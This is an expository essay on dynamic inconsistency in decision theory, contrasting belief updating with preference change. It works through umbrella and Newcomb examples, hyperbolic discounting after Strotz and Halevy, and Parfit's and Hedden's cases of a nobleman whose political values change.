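# Dynamic inconsistency from changed preferences and from updated beliefs

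## What dynamic inconsistency is, and when learning causes none

An agent is dynamically inconsistent when the choice it would fix in advance for some situation differs from the choice it makes when that situation arises. Economists, who often call this "time inconsistency", study it, as do game theorists and philosophers. Much of the interest is in ordinary weakness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes a saver who means to put money aside for retirement but, as each chance to save comes near, prefers to spend the money on one more indulgence. An agent can also depart from its plan without any weakness, because of something it has learned. *Updateless Decision Theory*, by abramdemski and JoshuaFox on the forum LessWrong, groups the two kinds together, citing hyperbolic discounting, in which the relative weight of two rewards shifts as they come nearer,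 and counterfactual mugging, a thought experiment in which an agent that has just lost a coin toss must decide whether to pay.

The LessWrong Wiki's *Dynamic inconsistency* gives a small example. On Tuesday a man reasons that if he buys whisky on sale the next day and badly wants to drink it before the weekend, he should still leave the bottle shut. On Wednesday he buys it, badly wants it and drinks it, even though his plan covered this exact situation, including the temptation.

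A woman plans in the morning to go to the shop at six, hears at five that it is closed, and stays at home. She too has done something other than what she planned, but she isn't inconsistent, because in the morning she would have said to stay at home if the shop was closed. The LessWrong Wiki takes the same view of a smoker who thinks cigarettes are worth the money, then changes his mind when he learns that they cause lung cancer. He has updated his beliefs, and his earlier self would have agreed with him if told the same fact.

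So an agent that is consistent over time keeps to a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every observation it might make. The woman kept to the policy of going to the shop if it was open and staying at home if it was closed. "Go to the shop" is only part of that policy. One test for inconsistency, which abramdemski and JoshuaFox use, is to imagine offering the agent a chance to commit early. The agent is dynamically inconsistent if there are cases where it would strictly prefer to commit to something other than what it would do in the moment.

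Huttegger and Rothfus (2021), in *Bradley Conditionals and Dynamic Choice*, state the requirement for a whole tree of choices and observations. If a plan is among the best at the start, and following it can bring the agent to some later point, then the rest of the plan must be among the best at that point. They deliberately omit the converse because an agent that cannot compare the value of two options may later accept a plan it had first ruled out, and they see nothing irrational in that. They do think it costly for an agent to later reject a plan that was among the best at the start. An agent that foresees this may pay a fee now to bind its later self, which leaves it poorer by that fee than if its attitudes had not changed.

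### What goes into a ranking

An agent's ranking of its options at a given time depends on its utilities and its credences. Utilities are numbers that represent how much the agent values complete outcomes, regardless of how likely it thinks they are. Credences are the probabilities it assigns to claims. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by the agent's credences.

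Suppose someone is deciding in the evening whether to carry an umbrella the next day. She values a dry walk with free hands at 10, a walk with the umbrella at 7 in any weather, and getting soaked at 0. Her credence in rain is 0.38, so leaving the umbrella at home is worth 0.62 × 10 = 6.2. Carrying it is worth 7, so she prefers to carry it. By morning she could prefer to leave it at home for either of two reasons. Her credence in rain could have dropped below 0.3, the point where the options tie. Or her credence could have stayed at 0.38 while she came to dislike carrying the umbrella more, so that a walk with it was worth only 5 to her.

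People would say that "her preferences changed" on both mornings, and much of the confusion starts here. On the first morning, learning changed her ranking. Only on the second did her preferences change in the sense that matters here, which is a change in utilities, including any change in the weight she gives to the same reward on the same date.

The standard for learning is that an agent updates, or conditions, which means replacing each credence with its earlier value conditional on what the agent has learned. Suppose the umbrella owner will hear a forecast in the morning. The evening before, she has credence 0.32 in a rain forecast followed by rain, 0.08 in a rain forecast followed by dry weather, 0.06 in a dry forecast followed by rain, and 0.54 in a dry forecast followed by dry weather. If she updates on a dry forecast, her new credence in rain is 0.06 divided by 0.60, or 0.1. If she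 updates on a rain forecast, it is 0.32 divided by 0.40, or 0.8.

### Why a Bayesian with fixed utilities keeps to her plan

When the forecast is dry, the umbrella owner's ranking flips, because carrying the umbrella is still worth 7 but leaving it behind is now worth 9. This doesn't make her inconsistent. The reason is arithmetical, and everything later depends on it.

Start with the expected utility of a whole policy, judged in the evening. It is a sum over every way the world might be, each weighted by its credence. Now sort those possible worlds by what the agent would observe in them. Each world falls under one observation E, and in all the worlds under E the policy prescribes the same action, because the agent can't tell them apart. Within each group, divide every credence by P(E), the chance of that observation, and multiply the group's total by P(E) to compensate. The divided credences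 are the ones the agent will hold after conditioning on E. So:

EU(policy) = sum over observations E of P(E) × EU(action at E, given E)

The second factor in each term is the expected utility that the later self will compute when it sees E and decides what to do. If P(E) doesn't depend on the policy, and the payoffs under other observations don't depend on what the agent would do at E, then changing the action at E changes only the term for E, so the agent can maximise each term separately. Since P(E) is fixed and positive, maximising a term means maximising the expected utility of the action given E. The policy that was best in the evening therefore prescribes, at each observation, an action that the later self also finds best.

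With two forecasts and two actions there are four policies to check.

| Policy | Value on a rain forecast (chance 0.4) | Value on a dry forecast (chance 0.6) | Expected utility in the evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry it whatever the forecast | 7 | 7 | 7.0 |
| Leave it whatever the forecast | 2 | 9 | 6.2 |
| Carry it only on a rain forecast | 7 | 9 | 8.2 |
| Carry it only on a dry forecast | 2 | 7 | 5.0 |

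The third policy is best in the evening because it has the larger number in each column. Her later self looks at only one column and makes the same choice. Her evening ranking of the bare options put carrying first, but that ranking applied only if she had to decide without a forecast.

The proof appears in several literatures. The blog post *Accuracy-based argument for Conditionalization* (2013) gives a version by the philosopher Brown, who used it to defend conditioning. An agent who conditions and then maximises expected utility does as well as possible within each cell of evidence. Summing over the cells shows that no other way of updating has higher expected utility by the agent's earlier credences. Huttegger and Rothfus argue by substitution. If the best plan had a suboptimal continuation under some observation, the agent could replace that continuation with a better one and keep the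 rest of the plan. The result would be better than the best plan, which is impossible. Their argument depends on a condition they call Additivity, which lets the agent value each branch of a plan separately.

Learning of this sort can never produce one kind of reversal. In *Bayes Contingent Plans*, Green and Park (1993) imagine someone who can go to a concert, go to the opera or stay at home, and who doesn't know which of two operas is playing. He is inclined to go to the opera, but after checking the newspaper he stays at home, whichever opera is playing. No Bayesian with fixed utilities behaves like this. The value he places on an option beforehand is the average of the values he expects to place on it afterwards, so if he would prefer staying at home whichever opera he found listed, he must have preferred it before he looked.

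Green and Park also prove a converse for a finite set of actions and observations. Any contingent plan that avoids this pattern and names at least one action for every sequence of observations fits some Bayesian agent, provided the utility of an action may vary with the state of the world. An observer who may choose the utilities and credences freely can therefore explain much apparent wavering as learning, so behaviour alone is weaker evidence of inconsistency than it looks.

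The same arithmetic shows why information is worth having. The umbrella owner's highest expected utility is 7 without a forecast and 8.2 with one, so she should be willing to give up anything less than 1.2 units of utility to hear it. The LessWrong post *The entangled dimensions of decision theory* sets out the general theorem, which Good proved in 1967. Free evidence never has negative value for an expected-utility maximiser who updates by conditioning, as long as observing it doesn't change anything that affects the payoffs and the agent remains free to ignore it.

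All this assumes that agents maximise expected utility, and some don't. Under a rank-dependent rule, for instance, an outcome's weight depends partly on whether it is among the best or the worst on offer. When information rules out some possibilities, the remaining ones change rank and therefore weight. As *The entangled dimensions of decision theory* explains, an agent that reapplies the rule to what remains may then overturn its own plan even though its tastes haven't changed. Galanis (2021) makes a similar point about people averse to unknown probabilities. Unlike expected utility maximisers, they must generally give up either dynamic consistency or the principle that unrealised events and forgone payoffs should not affect present choice.

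### Three ways the result fails

The simplest failure occurs when the later self uses different utilities. Suppose that in the evening the umbrella's owner subtracts 3 units for the nuisance of carrying it, which gives carrying it a value of 7. At the door, she subtracts 9 instead. After a forecast of rain, leaving the umbrella is worth 2, as she foresaw, but carrying it is now worth only 1, so she leaves without it. Her credences changed just as she expected when she made the plan. A hyperbolic discounter breaks its plans in this way, because the passing of time alone is enough to shift its weights.

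In the other two failures, the agent's utilities do not change. Both involve a predictor, meaning a person, machine or public that acts on a forecast of what the agent would do.

In one of them, the chance of making an observation depends on what the agent would do after making it. Suppose a neighbour judges character so well that she lends umbrellas only to people who would return them. Having the umbrella is worth 5, the walk to return it subtracts 1, and borrower and lender will have no further dealings. Someone whose policy is to return it gets 5 − 1 = 4, while someone whose policy is to keep it is never lent one and gets 0. Returning is therefore the better policy ex ante, as judged by the credences held before the evidence arrives. But ex post, once the borrower has the umbrella, keeping it yields 5 and returning it yields 4. P(E) was fixed in the proof, but here it is 1 under the policy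 of returning and 0 under the policy of keeping, so maximising the later factor alone no longer maximises the product.

The dependence can be partial. Huttegger and Rothfus describe how one plan can look better than another overall, even though its continuation is worse in every branch, if adopting it is good evidence that the agent is in a fortunate branch. In a made-up example, plan A yields 0 in a poor branch and 10 in a rich one, while plan B yields 1 and 11. B is better by 1 in either branch. But if adopting A goes with a 90 per cent chance of the rich branch, and adopting B with a 90 per cent chance of the poor one, A has an expected value of 9 and B of 2. An agent that adopts A will wish it were following B once it learns which branch it is in.

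In the remaining failure, the chances are fixed, but the payoff in another branch depends on what the agent would do at E. Suppose a storm is due on one day only, and a fair coin settles whether the agent or its neighbour has a spare umbrella. Lending the umbrella has a payoff of −1, and borrowing it has a payoff of 5. If the neighbour has the spare, she will lend it only if she predicts that the agent would have lent had the coin fallen the other way. The policy of lending has an expected payoff of ½ × (−1) + ½ × 5 = 2, and refusing has 0. If the coin then gives the agent the spare, lending has a payoff of −1 with no chance of the 5, because the agent has conditioned on the result and now assigns the other branch probability zero. It refuses, though before the toss it would have committed to lending. Counterfactual mugging has this structure, with larger sums.

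Both agents updated their beliefs correctly, and each still wants what it wanted before. An agent can avoid the reversal by carrying out the policy that was best ex ante, even after it learns which observation occurred. Decision theorists call this updateless choice.

### Causal and evidential decision theory

By the time the agent acts, both neighbours have already made their forecasts. Decision theorists disagree about how an agent should take into account a link between its present act and a past prediction, and the standard test case is Newcomb's problem. A predictor has set out two boxes, an open one that holds $1,000 and a closed one. The closed box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor forecast that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if it forecast that the agent would take both. The forecast is right 99 per cent of the time, whichever choice the agent makes. The agent now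 chooses between taking the closed box and taking both, without looking inside the closed one.

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility conditional on performing it. Given that the agent takes only the closed box, the box contains $1,000,000 with probability 0.99, so one-boxing has an expected value of $990,000. Given that the agent takes both boxes, it gets $1,001,000 with probability 0.01 and $1,000 with probability 0.99, for an expected value of $11,000, so an EDT agent takes only the closed box.

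Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the action whose causal effects have the highest expected utility, given the agent's present credences. The closed box is already either full or empty, and the agent can't change that now. If its credence that the box is full is q, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × q and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, so a CDT agent takes both boxes whatever q is. Two-boxing is said to dominate one-boxing because it does better in every state of the world. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan 2023) describes Newcomb problems as the general class of cases in which CDT and EDT disagree and EDT prescribes a dominated act. *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* (Skyrms 1990) traces the trouble to acts that are evidence about earlier states of the world without causing them. A CDT agent and an EDT agent can agree about every physical fact of the case, but they differ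 over which probabilities to use when comparing the options.

CDT and EDT agents also differ in whether they keep to a plan. If a CDT agent can bind itself before the predictor makes its forecast, it binds itself to taking one box, because doing so will probably cause the predictor to fill the closed box. Its expected payoff is $990,000, against $11,000 if it binds itself to taking both. If it can't bind itself, it takes both boxes when the time comes. It is therefore dynamically inconsistent, even though its utilities haven't changed and it has seen nothing unexpected. An EDT agent chooses one box whether it decides before the forecast or after it.

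In the closed-box problem, the sum over observations has only one term, because the agent sees two boxes on a table whatever its policy. The payoff within that term does depend on the policy. An EDT agent still counts this dependence when it chooses, because its act remains evidence about the box, whereas a CDT agent stops counting it once the forecast is past. Huttegger and Rothfus report a general lemma that explains the EDT result. If an agent ranks plans evidentially and updates by conditioning, making a choice never reverses its ranking of the plans still open. Only new information from outside can do that, and none arrives while the box is closed.

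Both definitions cover a single act. In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) found two natural ways to extend EDT to an agent that alternates between acting and observing, but only one way to extend CDT.

Philosophers disagree about whether a decision theory is at fault for letting its followers abandon their plans. In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, Schwarz (2021) grants that, on the face of it, planning and acting ought to agree for an agent that has stable desires, updates by conditioning, and knows it will choose rationally. In a two-stage version of Newcomb's problem, his preferred form of CDT still departs from the best plan. He doesn't call this a defect, because an agent controls only what it does now, and evaluating a whole plan as one option wrongly assumes that it also controls its later acts. EDT may be open to the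 same criticism. *Evidence, causality, and sequential choice* (2024) considers recent charges that both theories are dynamically inconsistent, and argues that under the assumptions about knowledge behind those charges, any decision theory that satisfies two attractive postulates would be inconsistent too.

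## A hyperbolic discounter chooses between a sooner and a later reward

A man can have $100 on day 10 or $150 on day 11. On day 0 he intends to wait for the larger sum, but on day 10 he takes the $100. He knew both amounts and both dates from the start, and he never doubted that he would get whichever sum he chose.

The reversal comes from the way he discounts, which means giving a reward less weight the longer he has to wait for it. Suppose he values each reward by this formula:

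value = amount / (1 + k × delay)

The delay is the number of days between his judgment and the reward, and k, which measures his impatience, is 1 per day. Economists call this hyperbolic discounting because the weight falls along a hyperbola as the delay grows. Each dollar stands for one unit of enjoyment on the day it arrives, and the man can neither save nor borrow. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, uses chocolate instead of money in his examples because people can save money.

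| Day of judging | Value of $100 on day 10 | Value of $150 on day 11 | Weight of day 11 relative to day 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.1 | 12.5 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 16.7 | 21.4 | 0.86 |
| 8 | 33.3 | 37.5 | 0.75 |
| 9 | 50 | 50 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 100 | 75 | 0.50 |

The last column gives the weight of a dollar on day 11 as a fraction of the weight of a dollar on day 10. Since $150 is one and a half times $100, he prefers to wait as long as this fraction is above two-thirds. It falls to two-thirds on day 9, one day before the first reward, and after that he prefers the $100.

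### What changed between day 0 and day 10

The man learned nothing about the world that bears on his choice. On day 0 he could have worked out the whole table, including the reversal. The sum over observations from the previous section has only one term in his case, for an observation that has probability 1 whatever his policy, and nobody acts on a forecast of what he will do. New evidence therefore can't explain why he abandons the plan. The economist Robert Strotz (1955) made the same point in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* about a consumer who drops yesterday's plan. The consumer's tastes have not changed unexpectedly, and he knows nothing new about the future. But he now applies his discount function, the rule that gives a weight to each delay, to delays measured from today instead of yesterday.

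The man's preferences change even though he applies the same formula every day. His weights on delays stay the same, so he always gives a reward today twice the weight of a reward tomorrow. But his weights on dates change. Between day 0 and day 10, the weight on day 10 rises elevenfold, from 1/11 to 1, while the weight on day 11 rises only sixfold, from 1/12 to 1/2. If both had grown by the same factor, he would have ranked the rewards as before. Instead, he now gives the same dated rewards different relative weights, which is a change in his utilities.

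### Exponential and quasi-hyperbolic discounting

An exponential discounter multiplies the value of a reward by a fixed factor δ for each day of waiting, so a reward n days away has weight δⁿ. The weight of day 11 relative to day 10 is δ, whether he judges on day 0 or on day 10. He prefers the $150 if δ is above two-thirds and the $100 if it is below, and he never switches. With δ = 0.9, the $100 and the $150 are worth 34.9 and 47.1 on day 0, and 100 and 135 on day 10.

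An impatient person can also be consistent in this way. On day 0, an exponential discounter with δ = 0.5 values the rewards at about 0.10 and 0.07, far less than the hyperbolic discounter does. He plans to take the $100, and he does take it.

Economists often use a simpler function that also produces the reversal. A quasi-hyperbolic, or beta-delta, discounter gives weight 1 to a reward today and β × δⁿ to a reward n days away, with β between 0 and 1. If β = 0.6 and δ = 0.95, the $100 and the $150 are worth 35.9 and 51.2 on day 0, 57.0 and 81.2 on day 9, and 100 and 85.5 on day 10. Because β multiplies the weight of every future day, he compares any two future days as an exponential discounter would. β does not apply to a reward today, so his ranking flips on day 10, one day later than the hyperbolic discounter's.

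### Strotz's consumer and his plans

Strotz set up the problem for a consumer who has a fixed stock to use up over a period of time and faces no uncertainty. At any time τ, the consumer ranks consumption plans by

value at τ = ∫ λ(t − τ) × u(C(t), t) dt

Here C(t) is what he consumes at time t, u is the utility of consuming it then, and λ is the discount function, which depends only on how far t is from the present. Strotz let u depend on the date because some dates matter for their own sake. A man may want champagne on 26 September because it is his birthday, and he will give that reason the same weight in March as in August. If he also values the champagne more the sooner he will drink it, the total weight he gives it will grow as the date approaches.

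On the best plan, the last unit consumed on each date has the same discounted value, since otherwise the consumer could do better by moving a unit from one date to another. When he reconsiders at a later τ, all his weights have shifted. The rest of the old plan is still best only if the relative weights of the remaining dates are unchanged. Strotz showed that this holds at every τ only if λ falls at a constant proportional rate, which is exponential discounting, with no discounting as the special case δ = 1. In his illustration, a person dividing consumption between 1957 and 1958 must give the two years the same relative importance in 1956 as in 1957.

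Any other discounter will want to revise his plans. Strotz called one who doesn't foresee this a spendthrift, and economists now call him naive. The naive man in the example plans on day 0 to wait for the $150, does nothing to protect the plan, and takes the $100 on day 10. His mistake can also affect what he does before then. If he is offered $10 on day 0 to give up the later choice, he refuses, because he expects the choice to bring him $150, which is worth 12.5 to him on day 0. He will actually take the $100, which is worth only 9.1.

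An agent who foresees his own reversals is called sophisticated, and Strotz described two strategies for him. One is precommitment, which means removing a later option in advance or attaching a penalty to it. On day 0 the man could instruct whoever holds the money to pay out only on day 11, or agree to a penalty of more than $25 for taking the early sum. On that day he values the later reward at 12.5 and the sooner one at 9.1, so he would pay up to $3.41 for either arrangement. On day 6 or 7 he would pay up to $5, but by day 9 he would pay nothing, and on day 10 he would pay up to $25 to get out of it. Strotz expected this regret, since without it there would have been no need to precommit.

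He found precommitment in savings clubs with poor rates of return and in his own choice to draw his salary over twelve months, although drawing it over nine would have earned him interest. He thought people would precommit more often if they were sure of their future tastes and opportunities. Because they aren't sure, they also have reason to pay to keep their options open.

The other strategy is consistent planning, which means choosing the best plan among those one's later selves will carry out. The sophisticated man works backwards from day 10. He foresees that he will take the $100 then, so he rules out waiting for the $150. If he has no other offers, he ends up with the same $100 as the naive man, but he expected to. If someone offers him $10 on day 0 to give up the later choice, he accepts, because the $100 is worth only 9.1 to him on day 0.

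Foresight can also leave him worse off. Suppose he can take $35 on day 8 if he gives up the later choice. The naive man turns it down because he expects the $150, now worth 37.5 to him, and two days later he takes the $100. The sophisticated man knows he would take the $100, which on day 8 is worth only 33.3, so he takes the $35. Yet waiting for the $150 would have been better by his weights on every day from day 0 (12.5 against 3.9) to day 8 (37.5 against 35), and also by his later weights, even if he still counts the $35 at face value. Shefrin (2025), in *Changing Utility Functions and Two-System Economic Models*, reports more generally that under hyperbolic discounting the consistent plan is Pareto-inefficient, meaning that some other plan is better by every utility function the person holds over his lifetime. He can reach that plan only by precommitting, because his later selves won't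 carry it out otherwise.

Strotz doubted that economists could settle which self's wishes should count, and compared the problem to weighing one person's welfare against another's. He suggested trusting people to divide their resources among future dates as long as none of those dates is near. By that standard, the man's judgement on day 0 deserves more trust than his judgement on day 10.

### Stationarity, time invariance and time consistency

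Experimenters often ask people, in a single session, to choose between two near rewards and between two distant ones. They then infer that anyone who is more patient about the distant pair will later reverse a plan. In *Time Consistency*, the economist Yoram Halevy (2015) separated three properties that this inference conflates. These are easiest to see in three comparisons that the hyperbolic discounter makes.

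| Comparison | Day of judging | Rewards | Values | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | $100 on day 0 or $150 on day 1 | 100 and 75 | $100 |
| B | 0 | $100 on day 10 or $150 on day 11 | 9.1 and 12.5 | $150 |
| C | 10 | $100 on day 10 or $150 on day 11 | 100 and 75 | $100 |

Preferences are stationary if moving both rewards by the same number of days, without moving the day of judging, never changes the ranking, so A and B must agree. They are time invariant if moving the rewards and the day of judging together never changes the ranking, so A and C must agree. They are time consistent if moving only the day of judging never changes the ranking, so B and C must agree. The hyperbolic discounter's preferences are time invariant, but they are neither stationary nor time consistent.

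Any two of these properties imply the third. If A agrees with B, and B agrees with C, then A agrees with C, and the same argument works from either of the other two pairs. Halevy's proof uses this argument for any amounts, dates and delays. Names vary in this literature, and Pettigrew uses "stationarity" for what Halevy calls time invariance.

Strotz's theorem assumes time invariance, because his λ depends only on the distance between a reward and the present. Without that assumption, a person can discount non-exponentially and still keep to every plan. Suppose a woman has the man's weights on day 0 and keeps their ratios afterward. On day 10, a dollar on day 11 still has 11/12 of the weight of a dollar on day 10, so the $150 is worth $137.50 to her, and she waits for it as planned instead of taking the $100. She violates time invariance, since on day 0 she would have taken $100 at once over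 $150 the next day. Some of Halevy's experimental subjects were time consistent but not stationary.

Stationarity in itself has little appeal as a requirement of reason. The blog post *Time consistency and stationarity* describes someone who likes wine occasionally but not two days in a row. She had none yesterday and will have none tomorrow, so she wants a glass today. She expects to drink wine in nine days, so she would rather have none in ten. Moving the choice ten days later changes her ranking, but her present and future selves agree about what she should drink on each day. The post argues that Halevy's definitions leave out what happens before and after the dates they compare, and that his result no longer holds once preferences depend on it.

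### Whether non-exponential discounting is irrational

The economist Paul Samuelson introduced the constant discount rate in 1937 for simplicity and denied that it had any bearing on how people ought to choose. In *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting*, the philosopher Craig Callender (2021) traces how it still became a standard of rationality. Strotz's theorem linked every other discount function to preference reversals, and economists hold that a trader can exploit anyone whose preferences reverse.

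Suppose the man in the example is due to receive $100 on day 10. On day 0 a trader offers to replace it with $120 on day 11, and he accepts because he values the new reward at 10 and the old one at 9.1. On day 10 the trader offers him $61 immediately for his claim to the $120. He accepts again because he now values the claim at 60. He ends up with $61 on the day he would have had $100, so he has lost $39 and gained nothing in return. Pettigrew proves that anyone who violates time consistency is open to trades of this kind.

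Without the trader, it is hard to say that the man has lost anything. If he takes the $100 instead of the $150, he does worse by 3.4 according to his weights on day 0, but better by 25 according to his weights on day 10. Calling this a loss means siding with his earlier self. With the trader, he has $61 instead of $100 on the same day, which is worse by either set of weights.

Callender replies that the trader has to know that the man will change his mind, and at what prices. People rarely meet such a trader and may reasonably expect not to. He compares the argument with Dutch books, sets of bets that guarantee a loss to someone whose credences break the laws of probability. Philosophers still dispute whether being open to such bets makes a person irrational or only gives him a reason to avoid the bookmaker. Pettigrew also denies that exploitability implies irrationality. The trades above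 also work only against a naive man. A sophisticated man foresees the second trade and refuses the first, though he may still pay for a precommitment that an exponential discounter would never need.

Callender also objects to the demand for consistency itself. Between the plan and the act, a person may acquire new information, tastes or values. Callender thinks people would find a man strange, not rational, if he explained that he bought a bright orange car because he had wanted one ten years earlier. But some of Callender's examples involve learning, and if a plan already specifies what to do after each possible observation, only changes in taste or value count against the demand for consistency.

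Callender's last objection is to time invariance, without which a violation of stationarity need not lead to a reversal. He thinks the best case for time invariance is the old principle that a mere difference in date is no reason to care more or less about something. Together with the argument from exploitation, this principle would imply stationarity and so exponential discounting. But it concerns only pure time preferences, which depend on nothing but the date, and Callender doubts that people can separate these from their other reasons for discounting. People age and come closer to death as time passes, and someone who expects to be dead by a certain date has an excellent reason to discount later rewards. Callender adds that steep hyperbolic discounting may be the best policy for people who face serious and uncertain hazards.

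In *Arbitrariness Arguments against Temporal Discounting*, Smartt (2021) defends the principle. He denies that it applies only to pure time preferences, and he argues that we shouldn't drop a rational constraint on someone's preferences just because it is hard to find out what they are based on. Greene, in *‘Pure’ Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias*, accepts a conditional version of Callender's conclusion, that if discounting for time is permissible at all, non-exponential discounting is too. But Greene holds that people should not discount for time at all, which would make the exponential discounter with δ = 0.9 as mistaken as the hyperbolic one.

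Callender later made the strongest case he could for the view he had attacked. In *Temporal Neutrality Implies Exponential Temporal Discounting* (2023), he derived stationarity from the idea that position in time should not matter to what a person values. Preferences are time consistent if it makes no difference how far an event is from the present, and time invariant if its calendar date makes no difference. The preprint, *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality*, still raises doubts about exploitation. It compares someone who discounts by 5 per cent at every step with someone who discounts by 4.99 per cent at one step and 5 per cent at all the others. Callender asks whether the second person is irrational if she has good reason to think nobody will ever exploit the difference.

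The preprint also discusses a reply by the philosopher Katie Steele. She proposes to assume time invariance, as she thinks Strotz meant to, and to include whatever is special about a date in the utility of the outcome. Champagne on a birthday is then a different good from champagne on another day. Callender likes this proposal because it isolates the reversals that worry people, in which someone ranks the same two dated rewards differently merely because the rewards are closer.

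One defence of discounting comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who held that a person may care less about her distant future selves because she will share fewer memories, beliefs and hopes with them. Arif Ahmed objects, in an argument Pettigrew sets out, that such connections fade quickly at first and slowly afterwards. A person will have lost many more passing memories an hour from now than a minute from now, but hardly any more in a year and an hour than in a year and a minute. Discounting by connection is therefore not exponential, and if it is also time-invariant, it leaves her open to exploitation.

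Pettigrew answers that reason doesn't require time invariance. A woman may be more closely connected to her next-day self on the day her first child is born than on an uneventful day, and may therefore discount less steeply. He concedes that if all her days are alike, she will be time invariant and a trader could exploit her. In that case, his defence of her depends on his claim that being exploitable doesn't make her irrational.

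Callender grants that exponential discounting is the right standard when little changes between the plan and the act, as when someone sets an alarm at night to get up for work. The man waiting for his $100 or $150 is in a similar position, because the example leaves out anything that might give him a better reason to change his mind. But Strotz would not have asked him to stick to his plan on day 10. He thought it irrational to follow a plan just because it had once been best, and required only that a person allow for his future reversals when he plans.

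## A young nobleman expects his political ideals to change

The man waiting for his $150 wanted money throughout, and only the weights he gave to dates changed. What a person cares about can also change. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagines a nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever changes his mind, and tells her to regard the man who asks as his "corrupted later self". In middle age he asks her to let him revoke the document.

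The nobleman is dynamically inconsistent, even if he has learned nothing new about land or peasants. His utilities have changed, because he now places less value on the peasants having the land. Strohmaier and Messerli, in *Preference Change*, call such changes fundamental, meaning that they don't come from new information about something the person already wanted.

Whatever happens to the estates, either the young nobleman or his middle-aged self will be disappointed. Calling the outcome a loss means judging it by the preferences of one of them, as it did when the discounter took $100 instead of $150.

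### Two donations that cancel out

Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, changes the story so that the man does badly by both sets of values. His Russian nobleman is a fervent leftist of twenty who knows that he will be an equally fervent rightist by middle age. He will inherit $100,000 at sixty. He can sign a binding contract now that sends $50,000 of it to left-wing causes. Whether or not he signs, he can give $50,000 to right-wing causes at sixty. The law allows no larger gifts, and if he makes both, their effects cancel.

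Hedden gives only the rankings, so the numbers here are made up to illustrate them. Suppose that at either age the man assigns a value of 3 to a $50,000 gift to his own side and −3 to the same gift to the other side. He also subtracts 1 for every $50,000 he gives away, and giving nothing counts as 0.

| Who receives $50,000 | Money he keeps | Value at twenty | Value at sixty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The left only | $50,000 | 2 | −4 |
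| Neither side | $100,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Both sides | $0 | −2 | −2 |
| The right only | $50,000 | −4 | 2 |

Other numbers would produce the same rankings, as long as he values the money somewhat and a gift to his own side more.

At twenty, signing the contract is better for him by 2 whatever he does later. It raises his payoff from 0 to 2 if he won't give to the right later, and from −4 to −2 if he will, because he would rather cancel that gift than leave it unopposed. So he signs, and at sixty the same reasoning leads him to give to the right. The two gifts cancel out politically, but he has spent $100,000. This outcome is worth −2 to him at both ages, while keeping all the money would have been worth 0.

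Hedden calls this series of actions a tragic sequence, meaning that at every time the agent prefers some other possible series. The discounter who let a trader turn his $100 into $61 also carried out a tragic sequence, since on both day 0 and day 10 he would have preferred to keep the $100. He did not carry one out when he merely took the $100 instead of the $150, because on day 10 he preferred the $100.

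A tragic sequence can occur without any change in values. In another of Hedden's examples, someone prefers apple pie to blueberry, blueberry to cherry, and cherry to apple. She has one of each and pays ten cents for each of three swaps, ending up with the same pies and 30 cents less. Philosophers often conclude from such losses that preferences like hers are irrational. Hedden observes that they have been reluctant to conclude the same about people whose preferences change, although the pattern of loss is the same. He rejects the inference in both cases, arguing that a person only ever chooses what to do now, never a whole sequence.

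### A prisoner's dilemma between two times

In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two prisoners does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Hedden treats the nobleman at twenty and at sixty as the two prisoners, and donating as betrayal. Unlike the prisoners, the older man knows what the younger one chose, but he prefers to donate whether or not the younger one donated. If only the older man donates, the right gets $50,000 unopposed, which is the worst outcome by the young man's values.

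In *Time-slice rationality*, Hedden defends the general thesis behind the comparison. He thinks that when we judge whether someone is rational, the relation between a person at two times is not importantly different from the relation between two people.

Parfit had already described what he called intertemporal dilemmas, in which a person who always does what best achieves his present aims achieves less of what he aims for over time. His example was his own untidiness. At any moment, he best served his present aims by not wasting energy on tidying up, but because he never tidied, he achieved less at each later time.

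Discounting does not cause the nobleman's reversal. Both gifts come out of the inheritance, so all four outcomes are forty years away for the young man, and any discount function multiplies their values by the same factor. If he discounted exponentially by 2 per cent a year, the factor would be about 0.45, and the values in the table would shrink to 0.9, 0, −0.9 and −1.8, still in the same order. When he is sixty, the outcomes are no longer delayed, and their order is different because he now values a gift to the right at 3 instead of −3.

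In Strotz's formula, the discounter's reversal between the $100 and the $150 came from the discount function λ, but the nobleman's comes from a change in the utility function u. Exponential discounting would prevent the discounter's reversal but not the nobleman's.

### Whose values should govern the choice

Parfit contrasts two theories of what a person has reason to do. Under the Present-aim Theory, he has most reason to do whatever best achieves his present aims. Under the Self-interest Theory, he has most reason to do whatever is best for his life as a whole. On one version, that means whatever best fulfils all his desires over his lifetime, so he must give a desire he will have at sixty as much weight as one he has today.

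Parfit tests the Self-interest Theory on an example from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. A young man values sex, spontaneity, risk and strong emotions, and believes that in twenty years he will value security, status, wealth and tranquillity. If he must give his present and future values equal weight, he shouldn't sign a petition that might seriously embarrass his conservative middle-aged self, unless an impartial calculation favours signing. Parfit thinks this treats ideals as mere tastes. If the young man believes that some ideals are better justified than others, Parfit argues, it would be clearly irrational, and perhaps logically impossible, for him to give the same weight to ideals he accepts and ideals he finds contemptible. The argument covers only desires that rest on a judgement of value, as the nobleman's political desires do.

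This is a strong case for acting on one's current values. But if the nobleman does so at both twenty and sixty, he makes both donations. Parfit accepts such results because the Present-aim Theory is about what a person has reason to do at each time, and the man does that both times. He adds that a defender of the self-interest theory can't easily object. In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, people who all pursue their own interests do worse by their own interests, and the defender doesn't count that against his theory.

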